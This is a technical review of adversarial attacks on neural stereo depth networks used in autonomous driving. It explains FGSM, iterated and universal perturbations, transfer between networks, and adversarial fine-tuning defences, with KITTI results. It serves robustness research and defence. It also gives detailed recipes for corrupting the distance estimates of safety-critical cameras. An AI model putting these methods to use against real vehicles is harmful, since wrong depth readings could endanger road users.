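# Adversarial attacks on stereo depth estimation in autonomous driving, and the defences against them

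## How two cameras measure distance, and what an attack on them is

Stereo depth estimation measures distance from two photographs taken at the same moment by cameras mounted side by side. The closer an object is, the more its position shifts between the two images, so the size of the shift gives the distance. The method appeals to builders of self-driving cars and robots because cameras cost much less than lidar, a scanner that times laser pulses. Stereo also gives distances in metres, whereas an image from a single camera doesn't determine the scale of the scene.

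Neural networks now find these shifts more accurately than any other software, but a small, carefully computed change to a network's input can cause a disproportionately large change in its output. Researchers described this weakness in image classifiers in 2013. Wong, Mundhra and Soatto found it in stereo networks in *Stereopagnosia* (2020), which they describe as the first study to look for it there. An adversarial attack on stereo depth estimation is a change of this kind, made to the image files or to the scene itself, that causes the network to output wrong distances.

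### From shift to distance

Two cameras on a car never point in exactly parallel directions, so software first warps the images until any scene point lies on the same row in both. This step is rectification. It reduces the search for a point's partner from the whole image to a single row. If a point appears at column x in the left image and at column x − d in the right, then d is its disparity, and its distance Z follows from similar triangles, as Chang and Chen (2018), in *Pyramid Stereo Matching Network*, set out:

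$$Z = \frac{f \cdot b}{d}$$

Here f is the focal length of the cameras in pixels, and b is the baseline, the distance between the cameras in metres. Both are fixed properties of the equipment, so the attacks that Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) survey in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* all target d.

Take f as about 721 pixels and b as about 0.54 m, values like those of the car that recorded the KITTI road scenes. Their product is about 389. A car 20 m ahead then has a disparity of 19.5 pixels. An error of 3 pixels moves it to about 17 m or about 24 m, depending on the direction, which is unpleasant but perhaps tolerable. At 60 m the true disparity is only 6.5 pixels. The same error now puts the car at 41 m or at more than 110 m. In general a small disparity error Δd produces a distance error of roughly

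$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{f \cdot b}\,\Delta d$$

so each pixel costs about 1 m at a distance of 20 m and about 9 m at 60 m. The errors are lopsided as well: the ones that make things look too far away are larger in metres than the ones that make them look too near.

The usual benchmark, KITTI, also uses a three-pixel threshold. It is a set of road scenes recorded from a moving car, with lidar measurements as the correct answers. Under the rule in KITTI's *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015*, a disparity counts as correct if it is off by less than 3 pixels or by less than 5% of the true value. The D1 error is the share of pixels that meet neither condition. With the camera values above, the 5% condition matters only for disparities over 60 pixels, meaning objects nearer than about 6.5 m. The rule allows large distance errors for faraway objects. A disparity 2.9 pixels too small for the car at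 60 m puts it at 108 m and still counts as correct, so a low D1 error is weak evidence of accuracy on distant objects.

Two other measures appear often. End-point error (EPE) is the average absolute disparity error in pixels, and a few large errors can dominate it. "Bad 1.0" and "bad 3.0" are the shares of pixels with disparity errors above 1 and 3 pixels, respectively, without the 5% clause.

KITTI has two stereo editions. The 2012 edition has 194 training image pairs and 195 test pairs, according to KITTI's *Stereo Evaluation 2012*, and shows static surroundings. The 2015 edition has 200 of each and adds moving objects, according to KITTI's *Stereo Evaluation*. These are far too few pairs to train a large network from scratch, and the lidar covers only some of the pixels. Most networks are therefore trained first on Scene Flow, a collection of computer-generated scenes with a correct disparity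 at every pixel. Chang and Chen count 35,454 training pairs and 4,370 test pairs in it. They trained their network on Scene Flow and then on KITTI, and much later work does the same.

### What a stereo network computes

Wong and colleagues stress that where a surface is matte, well textured, steadily lit and visible to both cameras, the two images alone determine its distance, without anything learned from other scenes. Matching alone breaks down when one of these conditions fails. A patch of road behind a lamp post may be visible only to the left camera (an occlusion), so the right image contains no match for it. On a blank wall or in a clear sky, every candidate match looks equally good. Reflections and repeated patterns such as fences produce convincing but false matches. In these regions, a network relies on what it has learned about the shapes of roads, cars and buildings to estimate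 distance.

Most stereo networks combine the two sources in four stages.

The first step is feature extraction. The same layers, with the same weights, turn each image into a feature map, a grid of numbers that describes each location and its surroundings. Features are less affected by differences in brightness between the cameras than raw pixel colours are. Chang and Chen's network, PSMNet, computes them at a quarter of the image's height and width, then averages them over regions of several sizes so that the features of a car window, for example, include some information about the car around it.

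The network then builds a cost volume, a table with an entry for each pixel and each candidate disparity. It fills the table by sliding the right feature map sideways one step at a time and pairing it with the left one. PSMNet considers disparities up to 192 pixels, so with the camera values used above it cannot represent anything closer than about 2 m. For a KITTI image of 376 by 1240 pixels, the table holds 48 disparity steps at 94 by 310 locations, with 64 numbers in each entry, or about 90 million numbers in all.

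In the third stage, cost aggregation, the network cleans up this table. It typically uses three-dimensional convolutions, filters that run over height, width and disparity together, so that evidence from one location influences its neighbours. Kendall, Martirosyan and colleagues (2017) introduced this design in *End-to-End Learning of Geometry and Context for Deep Stereo Regression*. They explain that in a uniform region such as sky, the costs are flat across all disparities for any feature with a limited view, so the network can find the right disparity only by using wider context. Similarly, reflections on a windscreen mislead local matching, but recognising that the windscreen belongs to a vehicle helps the network identify the right surface.

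The last stage, disparity regression, turns the costs at each pixel into one number. If $c_d$ is the cost of disparity d, the network converts the costs into probabilities with the softmax function and takes the average:

$$\hat d = \sum_{d=0}^{D_{max}} d \cdot \frac{e^{-c_d}}{\sum_{k} e^{-c_k}}$$

The average can give fractions of a pixel, and it is smooth, so the network can be trained with gradients. Choosing the disparity with the lowest matching cost has neither advantage. The drawback, as Kendall and colleagues point out, is that every candidate disparity affects the average. If the probability is split evenly between 10 pixels (39 m) and 50 pixels (8 m), the output is 30 pixels (13 m), where there is no evidence of an object. They rely on the network to learn matching costs that produce a single clear peak in probability. Averaging helps an attacker because any probability a false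 match gains pulls the estimate towards it, even if the true match remains more probable.

An attack can therefore target both the comparison of the images and the learned filling-in. It would not be very surprising if tiny changes could upset the estimates for a blank wall, but Wong and colleagues found it much stranger that they could make a network override good evidence on a textured surface.

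### The networks under attack, and the ones that lead now

Much of the early attack research used three networks, which differ mainly in how they compare the images. PSMNet stacks the left and right features in the cost volume, and later layers determine whether they match. Kendall and colleagues introduced this approach and found it more accurate than subtracting the features or measuring a distance between them. They attribute this to stacked features keeping information about what an object is, whereas a similarity score records only how alike two places look. PSMNet led the KITTI 2015 ranking in March 2018 with a D1 error of 2.32%.

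The other two use explicit matching, which directly compares left and right features. DeepPruner (2019) is built around a version of PatchMatch that can be trained with gradients. PatchMatch is an older algorithm that guesses matches and spreads the good guesses to neighbouring pixels. DeepPruner uses the result to keep only promising disparities, so its cost volume is sparse. AANet (2020) correlates the left and right features, multiplying them together and summing the products, to get one similarity score per candidate disparity. It can then aggregate the scores with two-dimensional filters, which need less computation, and it adapts where it samples to avoid blending scores across object edges. Because DeepPruner otherwise closely resembles PSMNet, comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of explicit matching.

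The best networks have since changed in two major ways. The first is iterative refinement, which RAFT-Stereo introduced in 2021. The network starts from a rough disparity map, looks up matching evidence around the current estimate, predicts a correction, adds it and repeats. The second is the use of features from networks that estimate depth from single images, above all Depth Anything V2. According to *TRUST-Stereo* (Sohrabipour, Feng and colleagues, 2026), these features encode information about perspective and the usual size of things, which helps where surfaces are blank, repetitive or hidden from one camera.

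MonSter++, FoundationStereo and *WAFT-Stereo* (Wang and Deng, 2026) combine both ideas. WAFT-Stereo took first place on KITTI 2015 with a D1 error of 1.28%, against 1.37% for MonSter++. MonSter++ leads KITTI's 2012 ranking with 0.79% of unoccluded pixels in error, but Wang and Deng report that WAFT-Stereo does better under a stricter two-pixel threshold, with an error of 1.18% against 1.30% for MonSter++.

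WAFT-Stereo has no cost volume and never computes a matching cost. It first sorts each pixel into one of 40 coarse disparity bins. Then it shifts the right feature map by the current estimate, places it next to the left one and predicts a correction. In this respect the current leader is closer to PSMNet's stacking than to explicit matching, so the question the older networks raised about robustness still applies.

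These figures look better because the networks were trained on KITTI itself. When Wang and Deng trained their network only on synthetic scenes, its D1 error on KITTI 2015 was 2.88%, against 3.20% for FoundationStereo under comparable conditions. Testing a network on a dataset it was not trained on is called "zero-shot" evaluation. This is arguably closer to what a car faces on an unfamiliar road, and much current work aims to improve zero-shot results. *WAVE-Stereo* (2026) distinguishes two approaches: adding a large single-image depth network to the stereo system, or improving the training, for instance by having a small network imitate a large one.

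Speed is the other constraint. FoundationStereo needs about 0.7 seconds per image pair in Wang and Deng's timings, which is far too slow for driving. *Fast-FoundationStereo* (2025) aims for similar generality in real time. TRUST-Stereo takes about 0.05 seconds. It makes a coarse estimate, then searches only a narrow window around it. Sohrabipour and colleagues point out that in all such designs, if the coarse estimate is far enough off, the true match lies outside the window and later steps struggle to recover it. They see this mostly at object edges, on thin structures and around occlusions.

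### Perturbations and how to compute them

An adversarial perturbation is a small pattern that an attacker computes and adds to the input. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the two images, $f_\theta$ the network with weights θ, and y the true disparities. The attacker looks for perturbations $v_L$ and $v_R$ that make $f_\theta(x_L+v_L,\,x_R+v_R)$ as far from y as possible without changing any colour value of any pixel by more than ε, the perturbation budget.

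The standard tool is the gradient. Training a network means computing how a loss ℓ, such as the average disparity error, responds to each weight, and adjusting the weights to lower it. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss responds to each pixel value instead, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which dates from 2014, does this in a single step. Wong and colleagues apply it to each image of the pair:

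$$v_L = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_L}\,\ell(f_\theta(x_L,x_R),\,y)\big), \qquad v_R = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_R}\,\ell(f_\theta(x_L,x_R),\,y)\big)$$

The attack keeps only the sign of the gradient because it treats the loss as linear near the image. Under that assumption, the loss rises most when every colour value moves the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss, however slight that value's influence. The total increase is ε times the sum of the individual influences. A KITTI pair contains about 2.8 million colour values, so effects too small to notice individually can add up to a large one.

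The loss is not really a straight line, so one big step overshoots. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones, recomputes the gradient each time, and after every step cuts the perturbation back to the permitted range. Cheng, Wu and Healey (2022), in *Revisiting Non-Parametric Matching Cost Volumes for Robust and Generalizable Stereo Matching*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

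$$v^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(v^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{v}\,\ell(v^{t})\big)\Big), \qquad v^{0} = 0$$

where α is the step size and the clipping also keeps colours within the range that an image can hold. They use 20 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.03 or 0.06. Twenty such steps in one direction would add up to 0.2, so the clipping does real work: a pixel can hit its limit after three steps and spend the rest of the run changing its mind. Iterative FGSM, the name that Wong and colleagues use, is essentially the same procedure.

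Both methods as written need the true disparities. An attacker without lidar can use the network's own output on the clean images instead, but this makes the attack somewhat weaker.

The most common defence uses the same machinery. Adversarial training shows the network attacked images along with the correct answers, and its aim takes the form of a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_L,x_R,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|v_L\|_\infty,\,\|v_R\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_L+v_L,\,x_R+v_R),\,y\big) \Big]$$

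The inner part finds the perturbation within the budget that does the most harm at the current weights, and the outer part finds weights that keep this harm low on average over the training scenes. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so in practice a few steps of PGD approximate the solution. Cheng and colleagues use three steps when they fine-tune existing networks this way. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, which makes the method slow. They also note that it lowers accuracy on clean images and tends to protect only against the kind of attack used in training.

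Perturbations computed for the original network may fail against the defended one merely because its weights have changed. A fair test of a defence therefore uses an adaptive attack, in which the attacker computes new perturbations against the defended network.

### What an attacker knows and can reach

Attacks differ in how much access to the target network they assume. White-box attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, use its weights and gradients. Few attackers would have these for a commercial car, but the white-box setting is still usual in research because it comes closest to the worst case. Black-box attacks use neither weights nor gradients, and Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In the first, the attacker can submit images to the target network and observe the disparities it returns. In the second, the attacker cannot query the target, so they prepare the perturbation on a different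 network and hope it transfers.

Attacks also differ in how many scenes one perturbation must work on. FGSM and PGD in their basic form produce a pattern for a single image pair, so an attacker targeting video must compute a new pattern in time for each frame. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that raises the error across many scenes, including scenes not used to make it. The attacker finds it by maximising the average loss over a collection of image pairs.

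Attacks also differ in how the perturbation gets into the images. A digital attack changes the image data after the cameras have recorded it, so the attacker must break into the car's data stream. A physical attack changes the scene, typically with an adversarial patch, which is a visible printed pattern on a board, a wall or a vehicle. It needs no access to the car's electronics, but it cannot change the left and right images independently, as most digital attacks can. Both cameras photograph the same print, so each point on it has nearly the same colour in both images. This condition is called photometric consistency, and independent noise in the two images violates it. A physical pattern must also keep working as the distance, angle and light change. The pattern's visibility matters less, since drivers often pass posters.

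These labels can overlap. A printed patch is a physical attack, but its maker may have used white-box gradients to design it, and it must also be somewhat universal to be of much use against traffic.

### Comparing the numbers

Papers on attacks usually give the budget on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. Image files normally store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so multiplying the budget by 255 converts it to that scale.

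| Budget ε (scale 0 to 1) | Largest change on the 0 to 255 scale | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | about 0.5 | Wong and colleagues |
| 0.005 | about 1.3 | Wong and colleagues |
| 0.01 | about 2.6 | Wong and colleagues |
| 0.02 | about 5 | Wong and colleagues |
| 0.03 | about 8 | Cheng and colleagues |
| 0.06 | about 15 | Cheng and colleagues |

The smallest of these changes is half a brightness level. An ordinary image file cannot store a change that small, so an attack of that size exists only in the numbers fed directly into the network. The largest, 15 levels, can be visible on a smooth surface such as the sky.

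Error figures also need to be compared with care. KITTI withholds the correct answers for its test images, and some attack researchers measure errors on the training images instead. Wong and colleagues set aside 40 of the 200 training pairs from KITTI 2015 for testing. Cheng and colleagues use all 200, most of which the networks had already seen in training, and leave out occluded regions. In their table, PSMNet gets 0.16% of pixels badly wrong before any attack, while its D1 error over unoccluded pixels on KITTI's test server was 2.14%.

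Error scores also depend on image size and on which pixels are counted. Wong and colleagues shrink the images to 256 by 640 pixels to save computation, and a disparity error of 3 pixels at that width corresponds to almost 6 in the original. Liu and colleagues compute D1 only over the pixels of the patch, so a score of 100% means that the whole patch has the wrong depth, whereas in a study of image-wide noise it means that the entire measured scene does.

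## Perturbations made for a single image pair

*Stereopagnosia* (Wong et al., AAAI 2021) computed each perturbation for one image pair and one network, then measured how much it also harmed the results for other image pairs and networks. The title is an analogy with prosopagnosia, a neurological condition in which a person sees a face clearly but cannot recognise it. Similarly, the two images contain the evidence for the right distance, but the network outputs a wrong one.

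### Why stereo ought to resist

A single photograph is consistent with infinitely many scenes. A toy car near the camera and a real car far away can produce the same image, so a network that estimates depth from one image has to rely on what it learned in training about which scenes are more likely. For this reason, Wong and colleagues did not find it very surprising that small perturbations can change single-image depth estimates.

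An attacker has much less freedom with two images than with one. Where a surface has texture and both cameras see it, a wrong disparity pairs up two patches that look different. Older methods such as semi-global matching, which compares pixels and then optimises the result along paths through the image, find the right pairing without training. *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets* (Berger, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes this in terms of likelihood, meaning how well a proposed distance explains the images. For one image the likelihood is flat, so an attacker can push the estimate to any distance. For a textured point in a stereo pair, the likelihood peaks at the true distance, and an attacker can't move that peak without visibly changing the images.

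The largest perturbation budget in *Stereopagnosia* is 0.02, or about 5 brightness levels out of 255, so two corresponding points that started out identical can end up at most about 10 levels apart. The letters on a number plate may differ from their background by a hundred levels or more. A program that directly compared small windows of raw pixels would therefore still find the true match easily.

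### Gradient attacks on two images

The one-step attack, FGSM, needs little adapting beyond a separate gradient for each image. The iterated version takes 40 small steps and recomputes both gradients after each one, so each change to one image takes account of earlier changes to the other. For the three smaller budgets, Wong and colleagues set the step size to a fortieth of the budget, so a colour value reaches its limit only if all 40 steps move it the same way. For the largest budget, 0.02, they used a tenth of the budget. Larger steps worked poorly at small budgets, probably because the perturbation hit the clipping limit early and the remaining steps undid earlier progress.

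Their printed formula for this attack omits the running total, and without it no change could exceed the size of a single step. They report larger perturbations than that, so their experiments evidently used the usual cumulative rule. Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues (2025) give the full rule in *DispBench*, a toolkit for testing the robustness of stereo networks. They call the rule BIM and reserve the name PGD for a version that starts from random noise, though other researchers use the names more loosely.

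A third attack adds momentum. Gradients can swing from one step to the next, and averaging them over several steps gives a steadier direction. With I standing for either the left or the right image, the attack first scales the gradient to a standard size, then blends it with the previous average, and then takes the step:

$$g_I^{n+1} = \frac{\nabla_{x_I}\,\ell}{\|\nabla_{x_I}\,\ell\|_1}, \qquad m_I^{n+1} = \beta\, m_I^{n} + (1-\beta)\, g_I^{n+1}, \qquad v_I^{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(v_I^{n} + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(m_I^{n+1})\big)$$

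Wong and colleagues chose β = 0.47, which gives the current gradient a weight of 0.53, the one before it 0.25 and the one before that 0.12. Each update therefore depends mostly on the three most recent gradients.

The last refinement is meant for attacking networks the attacker cannot access. Iterated perturbations tend to overfit to one network, exploiting peculiarities that others do not share. A known remedy from image classification is to resize the image at random before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation builds up only from patterns that survive resizing. Wong and colleagues did this in half of the steps on average, shrinking the height and width to between 90% and 100% of their original values and filling the border with zeros to restore the image's size.

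In classification this is simple, because a slightly smaller picture of a dog still has the label "dog". A stereo pair has a correct disparity at every pixel, so the map of true disparities must shrink along with the images. The values in the map must change as well, because disparity is itself a horizontal distance in pixels. If φ is the resizing and padding, and w is the factor applied to the width, the new target is

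$$\hat y = w \cdot \varphi(y, h, w)$$

where h is the factor for the height. The height factor moves the values to new places but does not rescale them. At w = 0.9, a disparity of 20 pixels becomes 18. Without this correction, the attack would be pushing the network away from disparities 11% too large, some of which might be further from the truth than the network's own estimate.

On a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017, the one-step attack added about 0.9 seconds of computation per image pair, and the iterated attacks added about 30 to 33 seconds. A stereo camera recording 10 pairs a second would capture about 300 more before an iterated perturbation was ready.

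### Damage to the three networks

Wong and colleagues attacked the publicly released versions of PSMNet, DeepPruner and AANet. They tested them on the 40 KITTI 2015 image pairs they had set aside and on 34 pairs from KITTI 2012, using four limits on perturbation size, from 0.002 to 0.02.

Shrinking the images to 256 by 640 pixels roughly halves every disparity, so a car 20 m away has a disparity of about 10 pixels. Under the three-pixel rule, a point on that car counts as wrong only if the network places it nearer than about 15 m or beyond about 28 m.

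Random noise did almost nothing. They tried uniform noise across the whole budget and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of it, and the error stayed roughly constant at every budget. Computed patterns of the same maximum strength had very different effects on KITTI 2015:

| D1 error on KITTI 2015 | PSMNet | DeepPruner | AANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 3.27% | 1.15% | 1.33% |
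| One step, ε = 0.002 | 38.11% | 5.93% | 4.18% |
| One step, ε = 0.02 | 97.33% | 59.86% | 42.09% |
| 40 steps, ε = 0.02 | 100% | 100% | about 87% |

The iterated attack did more damage while changing the images less. By Wong and colleagues' measure of total size, its perturbation of the left image for PSMNet was less than half as large as the one-step perturbation (0.0213 against 0.0569). The one-step attack moves nearly every colour value by the full amount allowed, whereas repeated steps cancel out wherever the gradient keeps changing direction.

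In the study's pictures, the one-step attacks mostly damage regions with little texture. With a budget of 0.002, for example, PSMNet placed a region in the top left corner much too near, but most of the rest was unaffected. The iterated attacks also corrupted textured regions. Pictures are weak evidence on their own, but the 100% error rates confirm this, because the lidar points on the road scenes include plenty of kerbs, cars and foliage, and the estimate was wrong at every point. Lidar gets almost no return from the sky, so the damage there, which is the most conspicuous in the pictures, hardly affects the scores.

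Even at 100% error, the outlines of cars and people often remained recognisable in the disparity map, although the values inside them were wrong. Wong and colleagues suspect that the texture of these objects still produces distinct matches, which preserve the shape, while the network's learned filling-in supplies the wrong depth. They also found that white walls and skies needed much less noise than uniformly dark areas, possibly because white is at the top of the brightness range and produces strong responses inside the network that a small change can redirect. They left testing both explanations to later work.

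PSMNet did worst of the three networks. At the smallest budget, its error rate rose almost twelvefold, while DeepPruner's rose about fivefold. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to explicit matching in DeepPruner and AANet. Comparing PSMNet with DeepPruner is a fairly good test of this, although the released version of DeepPruner had trained on both KITTI editions, while PSMNet had a separate released version for each. But DeepPruner's advantage was gone after 40 steps at 0.02, when both networks were wrong everywhere. Explicit matching seems to make attacks harder without limiting the damage much. AANet held up better even under that stronger attack, but it differs from the other two in several ways, including its two-dimensional filters and adaptive sampling, so these results can't show which difference helped.

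Results on KITTI 2012 were similar. The iterated attack reached 100% on PSMNet and DeepPruner and 86.07% on AANet. Adding momentum weakened the attack, lowering these figures to 95.95% on PSMNet, 97.95% on DeepPruner and 66.49% on AANet.

Changing only one of the two images also worked, though less well overall. A one-step attack on the left image alone, with a budget of 0.02, gave PSMNet an error of 96.98%, almost the same as changing both images. DeepPruner and AANet withstood that attack much better. Iterated attacks on one image at the same budget came close to the two-image results for both PSMNet and DeepPruner. An attacker who controls the data from one camera might therefore need nothing from the other. Changes to a single image, like separate changes to both, violate photometric consistency, so Cheng and colleagues argue that no physical object could produce them.

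### Transfer to other networks and other frames

To see how well perturbations carry over from one network to another, Wong and colleagues tried every combination of their three. These are the KITTI 2015 results for the 40-step attack at a budget of 0.02, without momentum or resizing:

| Perturbation computed on | Error of PSMNet | Error of DeepPruner | Error of AANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 3.27% | 1.15% | 1.33% |
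| PSMNet | 100% | 13.74% | 8.46% |
| DeepPruner | 31.20% | 100% | 5.81% |
| AANet | 48.08% | 22.25% | about 87% |

Perturbations made for one stereo network always do some damage to another, but far less than an attacker could do with access to the target. The effect is also unequal, as perturbations made for AANet gave DeepPruner an error of 22.25%, while those made for DeepPruner gave AANet an error of only 5.81%. AANet was the hardest network to attack with perturbations made for other networks, and perturbations made for AANet transferred best.

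Wong and colleagues suggest that this happens because AANet uses only two-dimensional filters. The other networks also use such filters to extract features, so a perturbation that disrupts them works on all of the networks, whereas one computed on PSMNet or DeepPruner partly targets three-dimensional filters that AANet doesn't have. This explanation is reasonable but fits only half of their data. On KITTI 2012, the perturbations that transferred best came from PSMNet, which has many three-dimensional filters.

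One-step perturbations transferred to other networks better than iterated ones. One-step perturbations made for DeepPruner and AANet gave PSMNet errors of 55.47% and 53.55%, compared with 31.20% and 48.08% for those made in 40 steps. The iterated perturbations overfitted to the network they were made for, and random resizing reduced this as intended. It weakened the plain iterated attack on its own target but strengthened it on the others. Resizing combined with momentum was the best iterated method overall, since it transferred well and lost little effectiveness on the original target.

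On both KITTI editions, one-step perturbations computed on PSMNet harmed AANet more than one-step perturbations computed on AANet itself. An attacker with full access to AANet could also use the PSMNet perturbations, so the one-step attack on AANet did not find anything close to the worst perturbation. The resulting error of 42.09% therefore underestimates AANet's weakness, as the 87% error from the iterated attack confirms. One-step results may also underestimate the weakness of other networks that have been tested only with a one-step attack.

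Wong and colleagues also tested whether perturbations transfer to later frames of a video. They added one-step perturbations with a budget of 0.002 to the next image pair in the sequence. Those pairs had no lidar ground truth, so the researchers could only inspect the disparity maps. Disparities for skies and some vegetation stayed corrupted where the scene had barely changed, but the effect disappeared where large movements hid the original structures or uncovered new ones. They expect little effect on a different scene, although a single perturbation can work on many scenes if attackers optimise it for that purpose.

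The authors consider their attacks impractical because an attacker would rarely have access to the network and its loss function, and the computation is too slow for live video. They also argue that a car's other range sensors would prevent harm. They were more interested in using the perturbations to improve the networks.

### Blurring and fine-tuning

Wong and colleagues tested blurring as a defence against the perturbations, which are fine-grained noise. They applied a 3 by 3 pixel Gaussian blur at several strengths, and it increased the networks' errors on both attacked and clean images. Wong and colleagues do not explain why, but a blur strong enough to weaken the perturbation probably also removes fine texture that the networks need for matching.

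Their second defence was to fine-tune each network on attacked images. They took 160 KITTI 2015 pairs, added copies with one-step perturbations computed against the original network, and trained for 150 epochs (passes through the data). This takes less computation than full adversarial training because the perturbations stay fixed while the weights change. As a control, they trained another copy of each network in the same way on clean images only.

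They then tested the fine-tuned networks in two ways. The old attack used perturbations computed against the original network. For the new attack, they computed fresh one-step perturbations against the fine-tuned network, which makes it an adaptive attack. Both had a budget of 0.02:

| Network | Error before fine-tuning | Budget used in fine-tuning | Error on old attack | Error on new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
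| PSMNet | 97.33% | 0.02 | 2.74% | 13.84% |
| PSMNet | 97.33% | 0.002 | 27.03% | 23.74% |
| DeepPruner | 59.86% | 0.02 | 3.33% | 21.39% |
| DeepPruner | 59.86% | 0.002 | 17.99% | 13.01% |

Fine-tuned PSMNet's 2.74% error on the old perturbations is below the original network's error on clean images, but the new attack produces five times that error. For DeepPruner the ratio is over six. A low error on the old perturbations may mean only that the network has learned to discount that particular noise. Attackers act after the defence is in place, and one who obtains the fine-tuned network, or a close substitute, will compute new noise for it. The right-hand column is the better guide to the error under such an attack.

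The networks fine-tuned with the small budget show the reverse pattern, with less error on the new attack than on the old one. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that small perturbations teach the network something more general, and they suggest building robustness by repeatedly crafting small perturbations and training on them. The result can also be read less favourably, because an attacker can still reuse the old perturbations. Those give PSMNet an error of 27.03%, so its worst-case error is at least that high, and the new attack, at 23.74%, did not reach it. Small budgets also did not help consistently, since against the new attack they were better for DeepPruner (13.01% against 21.39%) but worse for PSMNet (23.74% against 13.84%).

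Even the new-attack figures are probably too low, because Wong and colleagues report only one-step attacks against the fine-tuned networks. On the original DeepPruner, going from 1 step to 40 had raised the error from 59.86% to 100%. Cheng and colleagues criticise the study for relying on the relatively simple FGSM attacks. This criticism is right about the tests of the study's defence but somewhat unfair to its attacks, since the iterated version is nearly identical to Cheng and colleagues' own PGD.

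Berger and colleagues, including Wong and Soatto, later found the same gap when they fine-tuned these three networks on universal perturbations. At a budget of 0.02, PSMNet's error was 2.96% on the old perturbation and 35.75% on a newly computed one. DeepPruner's error rose from 2.83% to 31.54%, and AANet's from 3.62% to 25.54%. Testing only on the old perturbation therefore understates the remaining error by a factor of about 7 to 12. Even on the new perturbations, all three networks did much better than before fine-tuning, when their errors ranged from 48% to 88%.

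Training against a stronger attack appears to do better. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned PSMNet with three-step perturbations and then ran a 20-step attack on it with a budget of 0.03. Only 4.14% of pixels were wrong by more than 3 pixels, compared with 89.91% for the original network under the same attack. However, 36.50% of pixels were still wrong by more than 1 pixel, and they tested on the same KITTI 2015 images they had used for fine-tuning, which makes the result look better than it would on new images.

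Better tools for repeating these tests are now available. The toolkit of Agnihotri and colleagues includes five attacks. One of them, CosPGD, avoids wasting effort on pixels whose estimates are already badly wrong by giving more weight to those whose estimates are still close to the truth. The toolkit initially covered four networks, but not PSMNet, DeepPruner or AANet.

### The cost on clean images

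In image classification, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on normal images. Wong and colleagues claim in their abstract that it makes stereo networks more robust "without sacrificing overall accuracy". They argue that a classifier loses precision because it has to change its basic filters to ignore the noise. In stereo, the geometry of the two images still determines depth wherever there is texture, so training on attacked images should mainly influence how the network fills in areas without it.

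The measurements support the claim for small perturbations. Fine-tuning with perturbations of 0.002 left the clean error of PSMNet and AANet essentially unchanged from that of the control networks. At 0.02, the error rose by about 0.4 percentage points. The paper calls this a slight degradation, which is fair in absolute terms, but the networks started with clean errors of only 1.15% to 3.27%, so the number of wrong pixels rose by roughly an eighth to a third.

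Cheng and colleagues concluded the opposite, writing that performance on clean images "drops significantly". After their adversarial training, PSMNet's average disparity error rose from 0.28 to 0.46 pixels. The share of pixels with errors above 3 pixels rose from 0.16% to 0.66%, and the share with errors above 1 pixel rose from 2.00% to 8.04%. The share above 1 pixel also rose for two other networks, from 1.42% to 6.47% for GANet and from 4.54% to 9.89% for LEAStereo.

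The two groups disagree less than their wording suggests. At the three-pixel threshold, PSMNet's error rose by 0.5 points in one study, and the networks' errors rose by about 0.4 points in the other. Most of the extra errors that Cheng and colleagues found were between 1 and 3 pixels, which the D1 error used by Wong and colleagues does not count, and the reduced image size hides even more.

Part of the rise in errors that Cheng and colleagues measured may come from training for 20 more epochs with different settings. They compared each network with its original version, whereas Wong and colleagues had a control that received the same extra training on clean images. But one-pixel errors in PSMNet quadrupled, which is probably too large an increase for the extra training alone to explain. Such errors are serious for distant traffic, where one pixel changes the estimated distance by several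 metres.

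## One perturbation for every scene, and network designs that resist it

Wong and colleagues' iterated attack was too slow for live video. A universal perturbation avoids the delay, because the attacker computes one pattern for each camera in advance and adds it to every frame from that camera. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed that such patterns exist for image classifiers. The pattern they computed for the classifier VGG-19 fooled every other network they tested on more than 53% of images.

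Berger and colleagues found fixed patterns that each upset stereo matching across thousands of different scenes. Stereo had looked harder to attack this way because the two images of a textured scene determine their own set of matches, and that set differs from scene to scene.

### Accumulating a pattern over many scenes

Berger and colleagues start with two blank patterns and go once through KITTI's raw driving recordings, about 47,000 image pairs. For each pair they add the current patterns to the images and take one small gradient step, much as in PGD, then trim the patterns back to the budget. For the pattern $v_I$ of camera I, left or right, the update is

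$$v_I \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(v_I + \mathrm{clip}_{\alpha}(\bar g_I)\big)$$

where $\bar g_I$ is the gradient and α limits how far one image pair can move any value. They tried values of α from 0.00005 to 0.0008, so a colour value needs between 25 and 400 full steps in the same direction to reach a budget of 0.02. No single scene can dominate. Changes that raise the error in only a few scenes tend to cancel out over the pass, while changes that work in many scenes add up.

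The attack uses the network's own output on the clean images as the correct answer. At the start the patterns are blank, so the output equals this target exactly, the error is zero and there is no gradient to follow. Berger and colleagues got round this by adding random noise to the target.

On one GTX 1080 Ti, the pass took about 5.5 hours for AANet, 7 for DeepPruner and 12 for PSMNet. The patterns for AANet and PSMNet still worked when Berger and colleagues used only 21% of the recordings, about 10,000 pairs, but DeepPruner needed more data. A camera recording 10 pairs a second would collect 10,000 pairs in 17 minutes of driving.

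### Repeating a small tile

A pattern as large as the image can reflect the layout of the training scenes. KITTI images nearly always have road at the bottom and sky at the top, and a full-size pattern optimised for PSMNet showed the shape of a road. Such a pattern may be less effective in scenes with a different layout.

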